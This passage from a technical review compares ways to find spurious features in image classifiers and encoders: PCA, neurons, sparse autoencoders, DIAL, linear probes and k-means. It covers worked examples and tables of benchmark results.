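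Five crowd workers then looked at each neuron's top five images, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated the feature. They voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Of 1,160 neurons across 232 classes, they judged 160 to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

One in seven is far more than PCA's 3 in 100, but the criteria were looser, because the workers only had to decide that the feature was outside the object. Singla and Feizi tested the features' effect separately by adding noise to the parts of the images that contained them. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features cut it by less than 5%. Over all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from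 noise on core ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't separate the two kinds of feature. Neuhaus and colleagues reply that it is still unclear whether spurious features alone can trigger a class, so they collected photographs of graffiti without trains.

Neuhaus and colleagues also ran PCA on Singla and Feizi's own network and compared five components with five neurons per class. The comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness because both methods used the same network, dataset and number of candidates. Only PCA found the bird feeder. The top neurons for a class often responded to similar photographs, while the PCA components picked out different groups. The team reports that PCA found more spurious features overall, even by the looser criteria. The people who developed the PCA method also judged the results, so an independent repeat would be useful.

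The result makes sense given how each method ranks its candidates. Suppose a feeder adds one point to the hummingbird score in 15% of photographs, and a long beak adds one point in all of them. The beak's average contribution is 1 and the feeder's is 0.15, so a ranking by average puts the beak first. The beak's contribution never varies, so PCA within the class ignores it and finds the feeder. The same reasoning suggests that neurons could do better at finding rails, which run under nearly every freight car and so could have a high average contribution despite varying little.

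### Whether neurons need untangling

Neurons may also have done badly because the networks were old. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition. He also co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced some of the best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If he is right, an auditor may not need to build a separate dictionary, because the network already has a readable one.

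Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Instead, neurons in his smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific types.

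*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes a harsher version of this test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one replaced about ten curve detectors for different angles. The account also reports that SAE latents responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. If that holds up, an SAE can make a network look more tangled than it is. Breadth isn't always a fault in an audit, though, since a latent for water in general may be more useful than one for ponds.

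Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. The most famous is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that it detects a V shape and that round things suppress it. Detecting a V shape would also explain its response to foxes and flames. In the second example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

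The V-shape explanation is plausible, but if it is correct, specialists misread a much-studied neuron for years because they relied on pictures of what activated it. An auditor with five top images per neuron could easily make the same mistake. A loose description can also fit almost anything after the fact. The check on what suppresses the neuron helps guard against this, and predicting its response to new images would help more.

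Auditors usually have to take the encoder they are given, but the 99–100% figure applies to a network that Cammarata redesigned. He says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

The published replies are mostly about interpretability in general. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the field's overall picture. None of these remarks gives a reason to doubt the result on the retrained image model, though Cammarata himself calls the essay a working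 hypothesis.

Other work on image networks suggests the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original network and found that at least some neurons nobody could interpret alone contribute to interpretable features. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also found directions that scored as more interpretable than neurons. They found these directions with k-means, which also beat an SAE. Neither result rules out Cammarata's explanation, because neurons that looked uninterpretable with older tools might be readable with his. But superposition remains a common view, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that there is "ample evidence" for it.

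For encoders like CLIP, it may matter more which vectors the argument covers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, distinguishes a transformer's neurons from its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. She expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. A CLIP vision transformer's embedding comes from the stream. So Cammarata could be right about neurons even if CLIP's embeddings mix features together, which would fit Rao and colleagues' finding that people rated SAE latents above CLIP's neurons. To read neurons in the inner layers, an auditor would need access to the whole encoder, not just its embeddings.

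The follow-up work on neurons is about language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons in these models sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Readable neurons can still be numerous. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family must keep about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest to leave its predictions almost unchanged.

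The most relevant result for auditing is in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons that they chose without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Someone could try the same method on an image encoder with a known fault, such as CLIP's response to the truck logo, and it would take less compute than training an SAE.

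## When the feature can be named: probes and text prompts

An auditor who already suspects that a bird classifier relies on water can label photographs and train a probe, write a text prompt, or look for water latents in an SAE. Critics doubt that the SAE adds anything in this case, and Peng and colleagues largely concede the point for text. The evidence for images is mixed, and most of it concerns whether removing a feature makes a classifier more accurate, which is only part of what an auditor wants to know.

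### Turning a name into a direction

If the images are labeled, the auditor can get a direction by subtracting the average embedding of the images without water from the average embedding of those with water. A probe's weight vector also gives a direction, and it usually separates the two sets better. Without labels, the auditor can subtract one text embedding from another, such as "a photo of a land background" from "a photo of a water background", which roughly cancels out whatever the two prompts share.

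If $u$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, this formula removes a fraction $\lambda$ of an embedding's component along it:

$$x' = x - \lambda\,(u^{\top}x)\,u$$

Picking SAE latents for the same feature takes the same labels or prompts. The usual rule compares each latent's average activation on the images with the feature ($P$) and without it ($N$):

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,P} - \bar z_j^{\,N}$$

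An SAE's decoder only adds up directions. If $f_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, then

$$\bar{\hat x}^{\,P} - \bar{\hat x}^{\,N} = \sum_j \Delta_j f_j$$

The left side is the same subtraction the auditor made, but computed on the SAE's reconstructions. Choosing latents by $\Delta_j$ therefore splits that one direction into pieces and keeps the largest.

Splitting the plain difference into SAE latents could be useful. Most water backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set appear with waterbirds, so the plain difference points partly towards ducks. An SAE may have separate latents for ducks and lakes, and a person can then discard the duck latents. But a rule that keeps the latents with the largest differences will keep both.

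### How DIAL removes a named feature

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, the most developed SAE method for this job. DIAL is designed to correct CLIP's classifications without labels or retraining. The user supplies image embeddings, class names and a prompt for each spurious attribute, such as "male" and "female".

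CLIP itself sorts the images into those that match the attribute's prompt and those that don't. DIAL then scores each latent by

$$S_j = \Delta_j \cdot \cos(f_j, e_a)$$

where $e_a$ is the text embedding of the attribute. A latent scores high if it is more active on matching images and its direction is also close to the prompt's. DIAL keeps the top latents until they account for a fraction $\alpha$ of the total score, ignoring signs, and drops those whose directions fit poorly with the rest. It then removes the whole space that the remaining directions span:

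$$\hat x_{\mathrm{clean}} = \hat x - \lambda\,QQ^{\top}\hat x$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, so this is the earlier formula with several directions in place of one.

DIAL corrects only images that CLIP seems to have misclassified. An image qualifies if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of the class CLIP gave it, or if most of its nearest neighbours received a different label. A grid search picks values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ that leave these images about equally similar to the two opposing prompts. The search uses no labels, but someone had to choose its ranges, which differ between datasets.

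DIAL+ doesn't need a list of suspected spurious features. It switches off each latent in turn and records which ones change CLIP's prediction for an image. It then removes the latents that do this most often among the images CLIP seems to have misclassified. An audit can therefore use it without labels, although the user still has to name the classes. Its weakness is that a latent for a genuine feature, such as webbed feet, can change the prediction just as a latent for lakes can, and DIAL+ treats both as spurious if they do so often enough.

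### DIAL against prompt-based methods

Yalavarthi and colleagues compared DIAL with several methods that work mainly through text. Ideal Words averages prompts that combine a class with each spurious attribute. Orth-Cali computes a projection that removes the unwanted direction. RoboShot uses a language model to identify features that might mislead CLIP, then removes those and keeps the helpful ones. TIE shifts each image's embedding along a direction derived from prompts, and it requires a label for each image's spurious attribute. A variant, TIE*, works without those labels. Both versions use extra data to decide how far to shift.

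These are the worst-group accuracies on five datasets. The CelebA task is to tell blonde from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and the spurious attribute is gender. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes, ISIC contains images of skin lesions, and the COVID-19 set contains chest X-rays. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14 for the first three datasets and BiomedCLIP, a related medical model, for the other two.

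| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style prompts alone | 73.35% | 31.93% | 18.06% | 42.21% | 44.83% |
| Ideal Words | 76.67% | 64.17% | 11.14% | 41.42% | 23.53% |
| Orth-Cali | 77.69% | 58.56% | 19.45% | 21.43% | 44.83% |
| RoboShot | 82.61% | 45.17% | 10.88% | 53.30% | 32.75% |
| TIE* | 84.60% | 61.60% | 19.84% | 61.11% | 50.22% |
| TIE | 84.60% | 78.82% | 20.19% | 65.87% | 52.17% |
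| DIAL | 85.24% | 68.69% | 19.90% | 68.42% | 48.28% |
| DIAL+ | 85.15% | 69.18% | 19.24% | 65.45% | 48.28% |

DIAL did best on CelebA and ISIC, and TIE did best on the other three datasets. This is a good result for DIAL because TIE had a label for every image's spurious attribute. But the lead on CelebA is under one point, and the COVID-19 gain could come from a single X-ray, since 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29 would give 44.83% and 48.28%.

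Results on Waterbirds also depend on the encoder. With the smaller ViT-B/32, DIAL reached 52.82%, behind Orth-Cali (54.99%), Ideal Words (60.28%) and both versions of TIE. DIAL+ reached 42.26%, barely above the 41.37% that CLIP reached with prompts alone. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. That may explain DIAL's result, but not that of DIAL+, which doesn't use the description.

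DIAL also helped on three other encoders. With EVA02-E-14-plus, for example, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 37.85% to 56.65%. It also made image searches on FairFace, a dataset of faces, less skewed by age, gender and ethnicity. Neither set of tests included the rival methods.

### How much of this is due to the SAE

The DIAL paper has no ablation that replaces the SAE with principal components, a probe or a plain difference of prompts. Orth-Cali comes closest, but it also differs from DIAL in that it works on the text side and doesn't single out misjudged images.

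Selecting those images doesn't involve the SAE, and it can matter a great deal. When Yalavarthi and colleagues applied the correction to every image, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 fell from 69.18% to 51.56%, below both Orth-Cali and Ideal Words. On CelebA, the same change lowered it by only 0.3 points.

The version that works best uses the SAE to help choose directions, then removes them with an ordinary linear projection, which isn't specific to SAEs either. Projecting out the space that the latents span worked much better than setting their activations to zero. Yalavarthi and colleagues think that zeroing leaves behind related latents that the selection missed, whereas projection removes them too.

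The paper argues that features overlap in CLIP's embeddings, so removing one damages others, while an SAE's directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. This is plausible, but the removal still takes place in the original embedding space, so it also shrinks anything that overlaps with the removed directions. An easy, direct test would be to project the difference between the "water" and "land" prompt embeddings out of the same misjudged images, tuning $\lambda$ in the same way. If that gave about 69% on Waterbirds, the SAE would be unnecessary for this task.

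DIAL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depended heavily on the choice of SAE. It was 68.69% with a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct embeddings at several levels of sparsity at once. It was 56.01% with a JumpReLU SAE and 41.51% with a BatchTopK SAE. A Matryoshka SAE trained on Waterbirds itself, with only about 4,600 images, gave 49.31%. On CelebA, all of these choices gave between 84.4% and 85.3%. An auditor without labels could not compute worst-group accuracy, and so could not use it to choose an SAE.

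### Choosing latents with labels

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports a similar experiment that uses labels instead of prompts. The team trained SAEs on the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and divided the training images by whether they had the spurious attribute. They then zeroed the latents whose $\Delta_j$ exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold using accuracy on each group in a validation set, which requires labels for both the class and the spurious attribute. Their CelebA task was the reverse of DIAL's, with gender as the class and blonde hair as the spurious attribute.

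The baseline applied the same procedure to CLIP's own neurons. The table shows worst-group accuracy at the best layer. The strict rule required the threshold to maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed rule allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy.

| Task and rule | Unmodified CLIP | Neurons set to zero | SAE latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
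| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.4% | 36.6% |

The latents beat the neurons in every comparison, and zeroing random latents had almost no effect. But the team tried several SAEs at each layer, so the top SAE result for CelebA is the best of nearly 60 combinations, while the top neuron result is the best of 12. The CelebA figures also differ by multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group had 180 faces. If so, the strict gain is six faces and the relaxed gain is 16.

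Waterbirds remained very hard even with labels. One possible reason is the mixing of ducks and lakes described above, since zeroing a duck latent would hurt the classifier. The team itself hypothesizes that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they become entangled with other features.

The team didn't try stronger baselines that the same labels would have allowed, such as projecting out a probe's direction or the difference of averages. An auditor with group labels could also retrain a classifier's last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

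The experiment on misleading text is more convincing because it includes a competing method designed for the problem. CLIP may call a photograph a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across it. To find the relevant latents, the team added words to ImageNet photographs and compared the activations with those for the originals. The two sets of images differ only in the text, so the selection can't pick up latents for things that merely tend to appear alongside text. The team then set 495 of 49,152 latents to zero, which lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The competing method, Defense-Prefix, inserts a learned token before the class name in the prompt.

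| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE latents set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The SAE roughly matched the rival method on two of the three test sets and did worse on the third, where the combination worked best. Simpler edits may work as well. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted five feature maps from CLIP and recovered the accuracy it had lost because of a logo, although on a different task.

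### Detecting a named feature

A more direct way to compare latents with probes is to measure how well each detects a labelled feature. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) report the numbers needed for this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, although they mainly argue that the most reliable sign of a concept is the few image patches that respond to it most strongly. For most concepts in their main test, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own patches exceeded.

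They used three datasets of everyday photographs and surfaces, with labels for concepts like grass, water, hands and railway track. These concepts are good stand-ins for spurious features because they often form the background to something else. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on CLIP ViT-L/14's patch vectors and also tried the average vector of the patches that show the concept. They then clustered the patches into 1,000 groups with k-means and used labels to find the cluster that best matched each concept. They matched SAE latents to concepts in the same way. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, when each image is judged by its highest-scoring patch.

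| Source of the direction | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.791 | 0.557 | 0.824 |
| Average of labelled patches | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.792 |
| Best-matching k-means cluster | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.786 |
| Best-matching SAE latent | 0.578 | 0.479 | 0.668 |

The SAE latents came last on all three datasets, and averaging over patches instead of taking the strongest one barely changed their scores. The probe's better scores are unsurprising because it learns from the labels. The loss to k-means counts more against the SAE, because both methods used labels only to pick the best match.

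The comparison isn't entirely fair to the SAE. Goldberg and colleagues used one ready-made SAE for a single late layer, because training their own would have been expensive, but chose the best of six layers for each concept when testing the other methods. A better SAE could narrow the gap, but if matching a probe requires searching over layers and dictionaries, there is little reason to use the SAE for this task.

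### Removal is weak evidence about discovery

In the main version of DIAL, the user names the feature, so the high scores show only that the SAE contains directions related to gender, not that SAEs are good at finding spurious features.

DIAL+ comes closer to discovery, since no one has to specify gender or water. But Yalavarthi and colleagues judge it by accuracy and don't report which latents it selected. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy by 37 points. The latents it removed may have represented water and forest, or they may have represented a mixture of birds and backgrounds whose removal happened to help. An auditor needs to know which, because an audit should identify what the classifier relies on, such as water. The paper does report that the latents are fairly interpretable on average, but that average covers the whole dictionary. Looking at the top images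 for the latents that DIAL+ removed would be easy, and more useful to an auditor than another accuracy score.

A poor removal score doesn't show that discovery failed, either. With ViT-B/32, DIAL+ might have picked the right latents and then removed them badly. Removal scores also depend on how many of the relevant latents a method finds, so a method that finds all 495 text latents will beat one that finds five, even though one clear latent may be enough for discovery.

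### Where prompts and latents fall short

How well a text direction works depends on how well the words match the images. DIAL gives a measure of this, because Yalavarthi and colleagues also tried ranking latents only by their similarity to the prompt, ignoring how active they were on the images. Worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds fell from 68.69% to 50.29%, and on ISIC from 68.42% to 55.84%. On COVID-19 it fell to 34.48%, which is lower than with the unmodified model. Ranking only by activation differences did as well as using both. CLIP can apparently sort images by a prompt fairly well even when the prompt's embedding is a poor guide to which directions to remove.

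Asking a larger model in plain words also has limits. Goldberg and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that accepts images, whether each concept was present. It scored 0.69 on COCO, compared with 0.83 for linear probes on the same model's internal vectors. The vectors therefore contained information about the concepts that prompting didn't fully extract.

Prompts also fail when nobody has a word for the feature. An auditor might think to write "red background" but not "slightly pink because of the lamp in one clinic". Rao and colleagues' automatic names for latents have the same problem, but a person can still look at the images that activate a badly named latent.

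SAEs also have gaps, because the dictionary may have no latent for the feature the auditor names. The CLIP steering experiments give a rough idea of their size. The researchers increased a quarter of the last layer's latents, one at a time, and checked which of 5,000 words each one pushed CLIP towards. These latents reached about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. The full dictionary would presumably reach more, but a text prompt gives some direction for all 5,000 words.

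### Features that people cannot see

A probe needs labels, but it can detect things that no one would notice by looking at images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 47 encoders to predict how each photograph was taken or processed. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the probes distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They did similarly well with three levels of sharpening and three of resizing.

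Predicting the camera is harder to test, because people use different cameras for different subjects and a probe could guess the camera from the subject. So Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each image, enough to stop the encoders from recognising its content. Probes on all the CLIP-type encoders still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers.

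These traces affect which images CLIP treats as similar. For one version of CLIP, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. For DINOv2, a later version of DINO, the figure was 54%.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then asked why encoders keep this information. They found that image settings correlate with subject matter in the training data. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. To test whether such correlations matter, they assigned each ImageNet class a JPEG setting and varied how often images in that class used it. Networks trained on these images encoded compression more strongly as the correlation grew. They also encoded resizing, aperture and the camera's manufacturer more strongly, though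 the researchers had not tied these to the classes. When JPEG settings were independent of class, probes for compression did little better than chance.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested whether classification relies on the traces, which a probe alone can't show. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. The test image shared its JPEG setting with images of its own class in one condition, and with images of all the other classes in the other. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions measures reliance on the traces. For networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, the gap was only about 2 points for compression and 6 for resizing, but it grew as they strengthened the correlation between setting and class. They found a similar pattern when they trained CLIP-style networks on LAION images with weaker and stronger links between camera settings and subject.

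The labels took almost no effort to collect, because the researchers compressed the images themselves and the camera details came from the image files. They also used such labels to repair an encoder, by training a linear layer to make JPEG settings hard to predict from its embeddings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other settings without harming ordinary classification. A hospital could likewise probe its encoder for every field in its scan records, such as the scanner model, the site and the date. This still detects only named features, but the auditor can test dozens of them without suspecting any in particular.

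Neither camera study fitted an SAE, so it is unclear whether one would have a latent for JPEG compression. Even if it did, the latent's top images would have nothing visible in common, such as a football match, a kitchen and a dog, and an auditor would probably dismiss the latent as uninterpretable.

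## When the feature cannot be named: PCA, matrix factorization and k-means

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature can fit PCA, matrix factorization, k-means or an SAE to the embeddings and inspect the resulting directions or clusters. The spurious feature is easiest to find if one direction or cluster represents it and nothing else. But a spurious feature tends to appear along with the class, so any of these methods can merge the two. A small example shows that SAEs have this problem as well as PCA.

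### A bird and its background

Suppose an encoder represents each photograph of a bird as

$$x = o\,u + b\,v$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, $b$ is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Half of the photographs show waterbirds, half have water backgrounds, and bird and background match in 95% of them. The auditor wants to find $v$.

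Both $o$ and $b$ have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so PCA starts from the matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its principal components are $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 1.9, and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 0.1. Neither isolates the background. The first component has waterbirds on water at one end and landbirds on land at the other, so an auditor can't tell from its top images whether it represents birds or backgrounds.

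All the matched photographs score zero on the smaller component, with waterbirds on land at one end and landbirds on water at the other. An auditor who saw both ends might well guess that bird type and background are spuriously linked. But this component has only a nineteenth of the variance of the larger one, and in a real embedding many unrelated directions could rank above it.

An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs four latents to represent birds and backgrounds separately, with directions $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. Each photograph activates two of them at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. Alternatively, the SAE could merge the two features and use one latent per combination, such as $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ for waterbirds on water. Each photograph then activates a single latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Ignoring biases, both dictionaries have four latents and can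 reconstruct every photograph exactly, so the L1 penalty favours the merged one. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but nothing in its loss favours the separate latents either. Both dictionaries reconstruct the photographs exactly if it allows two active latents, but only the merged one does if it allows one.

K-means with four clusters finds the same four combinations. With two clusters, it can split the photographs by bird or by background, and the average squared error is 0.19 either way. Even if it splits them by bird, the centre of the waterbird cluster is $u + 0.9v$, which contains nearly as much water as bird.

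### Merging in trained SAEs

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed merging in SAEs they trained on artificial data with two perpendicular features, each either present or absent. When the features were independent, an SAE with a single latent learned one of them cleanly. When the second feature appeared in 20% of the inputs that had the first and 10% of those that didn't, the latent mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty, but not under a strong one. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

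A strong penalty helped here but does harm in the bird example. In the artificial data, the second feature usually appears without the first, so a merged latent would have to be active on more inputs. A bird and its usual background nearly always appear together, so one merged latent can represent both. The success with two latents is encouraging for mild correlations, but it is weak evidence about a background that matches the bird 95% of the time.

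Features that almost always accompany a class can cause another problem, called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that stays inactive for New York because a separate New York latent is active instead. By analogy, a latent for rails might be active on empty tracks but not under freight cars, because the freight-car latent already includes the rails. An auditor who looked only at the latents active on freight cars would then see no sign of rails. Changing the size of the SAE doesn't solve both problems, because absorption is worse in wider SAEs and merging is worse in narrower ones.

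One way to check for merging is to change one thing in a photograph and see which latents respond. A merged latent for ducks and lakes should respond if the lake disappears and the duck stays. For a test of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as the pattern on the breast, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one object is missing from one of the two images. They matched latents to labelled attributes on ordinary photographs, then measured whether those latents switched on or off as they should in the edited pairs.

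For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, latents matched attributes better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. This suggests that many latents in the larger dictionaries tracked something that only occurred alongside the attribute. The problem was much milder for JumpReLU SAEs. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the 30,000 in *From What to How*. The same test would work for backgrounds, which they didn't edit.

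### Why the fitting data matter

Data in which birds appear on many backgrounds should make the two easier to separate. For PCA, this depends on the features having different strengths. Suppose the background is $s$ times as strong as the bird, so that $x = o\,u + s\,b\,v$ with $s$ greater than 1, and the correlation is $\rho$. The angle $\theta$ between the first principal component and $v$ then satisfies

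$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\rho s}{s^2 - 1}$$

With $s = 2$ and 95% agreement, the component is 25 degrees from the background direction. If agreement drops to 55% ($\rho = 0.1$), the angle falls to about 4 degrees. But if the two features are equally strong, the component stays at 45 degrees for any positive correlation, and at zero correlation PCA has no unique axes.

Variety also helps SAEs separate objects from backgrounds, because merging them then takes more latents. Suppose there are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of background. If each object nearly always has its own background, ten merged latents cover almost all the data. If every combination is common, the SAE needs 100 merged latents but only 20 separate ones. A dictionary with room for only 20 latents has to represent objects and backgrounds separately, but one with room for 100 can merge them, and an L1 penalty favors merging.

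This may partly explain why Rao and colleagues found a "beach" latent even though every bird in their classifier's training set had a matching background. They fitted their SAE to web photographs, where beaches often appear without gulls. Any of these methods would have had much more trouble if fitted to the classifier's own training set. PCA would have had the same advantage if fitted to the same web photographs, but they didn't try it.

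Broader data also have a drawback, because they make each feature rarer. If a feature has strength 1 and appears in a fraction $p$ of images, its variance is $p(1-p)$. Complete bird feeders appear in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, so their variance is about 0.13 within that class, but only about 0.00015 over all 1,000 classes if they appear nowhere else. But rails may vary so little among freight car photographs that only broader data would reveal them. An auditor could reasonably run PCA both within a class and across classes, since it takes so little compute.

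### How SAEs relate to k-means and PCA

Fel and colleagues showed that SAEs, PCA and k-means are all forms of matrix factorization. Peng and colleagues note that if an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA gives the lowest possible reconstruction error. An SAE can differ from PCA because it activates a different set of latents for each input.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice geometrically. A TopK SAE divides the embedding space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together. Within each region, the SAE is a linear map plus a constant. K-means also divides the space into regions, but it is less flexible than an SAE because it replaces every point in a region with the same centre.

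Budd and colleagues then asked which method of this general type reconstructs the data best, if each region can have its own linear map. The answer combines regions like those of k-means with a separate PCA inside each one. If region $i$ has mean $\bar x_i$ and its leading principal directions are $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$, the reconstruction is

$$G(x) = \bar x_i + \sum_{l=1}^{K} \big(\xi_l^{\top}(x - \bar x_i)\big)\,\xi_l$$

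An SAE can't beat k-means with one principal direction per cluster, because the SAE's regions have to share one dictionary. In a small check with 100 points in three clusters, the SAE had lower error than plain k-means but higher error than k-means with one principal direction per cluster.

The shared dictionary is easier to audit because a latent for water has the same direction in a photograph of a duck as in one of a boat. The third principal direction in one cluster is unrelated to the third in another, so an auditor using $G$ would have to read a new list for every cluster. But Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer did roughly that in about 13 hours, with classes in place of clusters. Clustering the embeddings and running PCA inside each cluster would extend their approach to images without class labels and make a stronger baseline for SAEs than PCA or k-means alone.

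### Finding labelled concepts in DINOv3

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful direct comparison in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether SAEs could help biologists notice undescribed traits. Because they couldn't score the discovery of unknown traits, they tested whether each method could rediscover concepts people had already labelled.

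They fitted SAEs, k-means, PCA and semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SemiNMF) to the patch vectors that DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, produced for ImageNet images. SemiNMF represents each patch as a weighted sum of directions with no negative weights, but doesn't require most of the weights to be zero. They then used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every region with one of 151 classes, such as "person", "road" and "toilet". For each class, they found the single latent, component or cluster that best predicted which patches belonged to it.

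This gave three main scores:

- **Mean average precision (mAP)** measures how well the best match for each class ranks that class's patches above all others. A perfect score is 1.
- **Coverage** is the share of classes for which the best match has an average precision of at least 0.3.
- **Purity** takes the 16 patches that activate a latent most strongly and measures how far they share one label.

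The table also gives the reconstruction error on ImageNet, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average vector. The last row uses Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, was trained on images paired with text.

| Encoder and method | Reconstruction error | mAP | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, k-means | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.795 |
| DINOv3, PCA | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.612 |
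| DINOv3, SemiNMF | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.696 |
| DINOv3, standard SAE | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.748 |
| DINOv3, Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.576 | 0.788 |
| Perception Encoder, Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.092 | 0.557 |

On DINOv3, the standard SAE covered about 40 of the 151 classes, compared with 12 for PCA and SemiNMF and 4 for k-means. The better SAE covered 87. These large differences are the best evidence so far that SAEs find recognisable visual concepts that simpler methods miss. Scoring one latent at a time suits auditing, because an auditor browses a list one entry at a time.

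Beattie and colleagues' examples fit the scores. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads, and PCA's best component for "toilet" had no obvious meaning. SemiNMF and the SAE found both concepts.

### How much of the lead is due to the SAE

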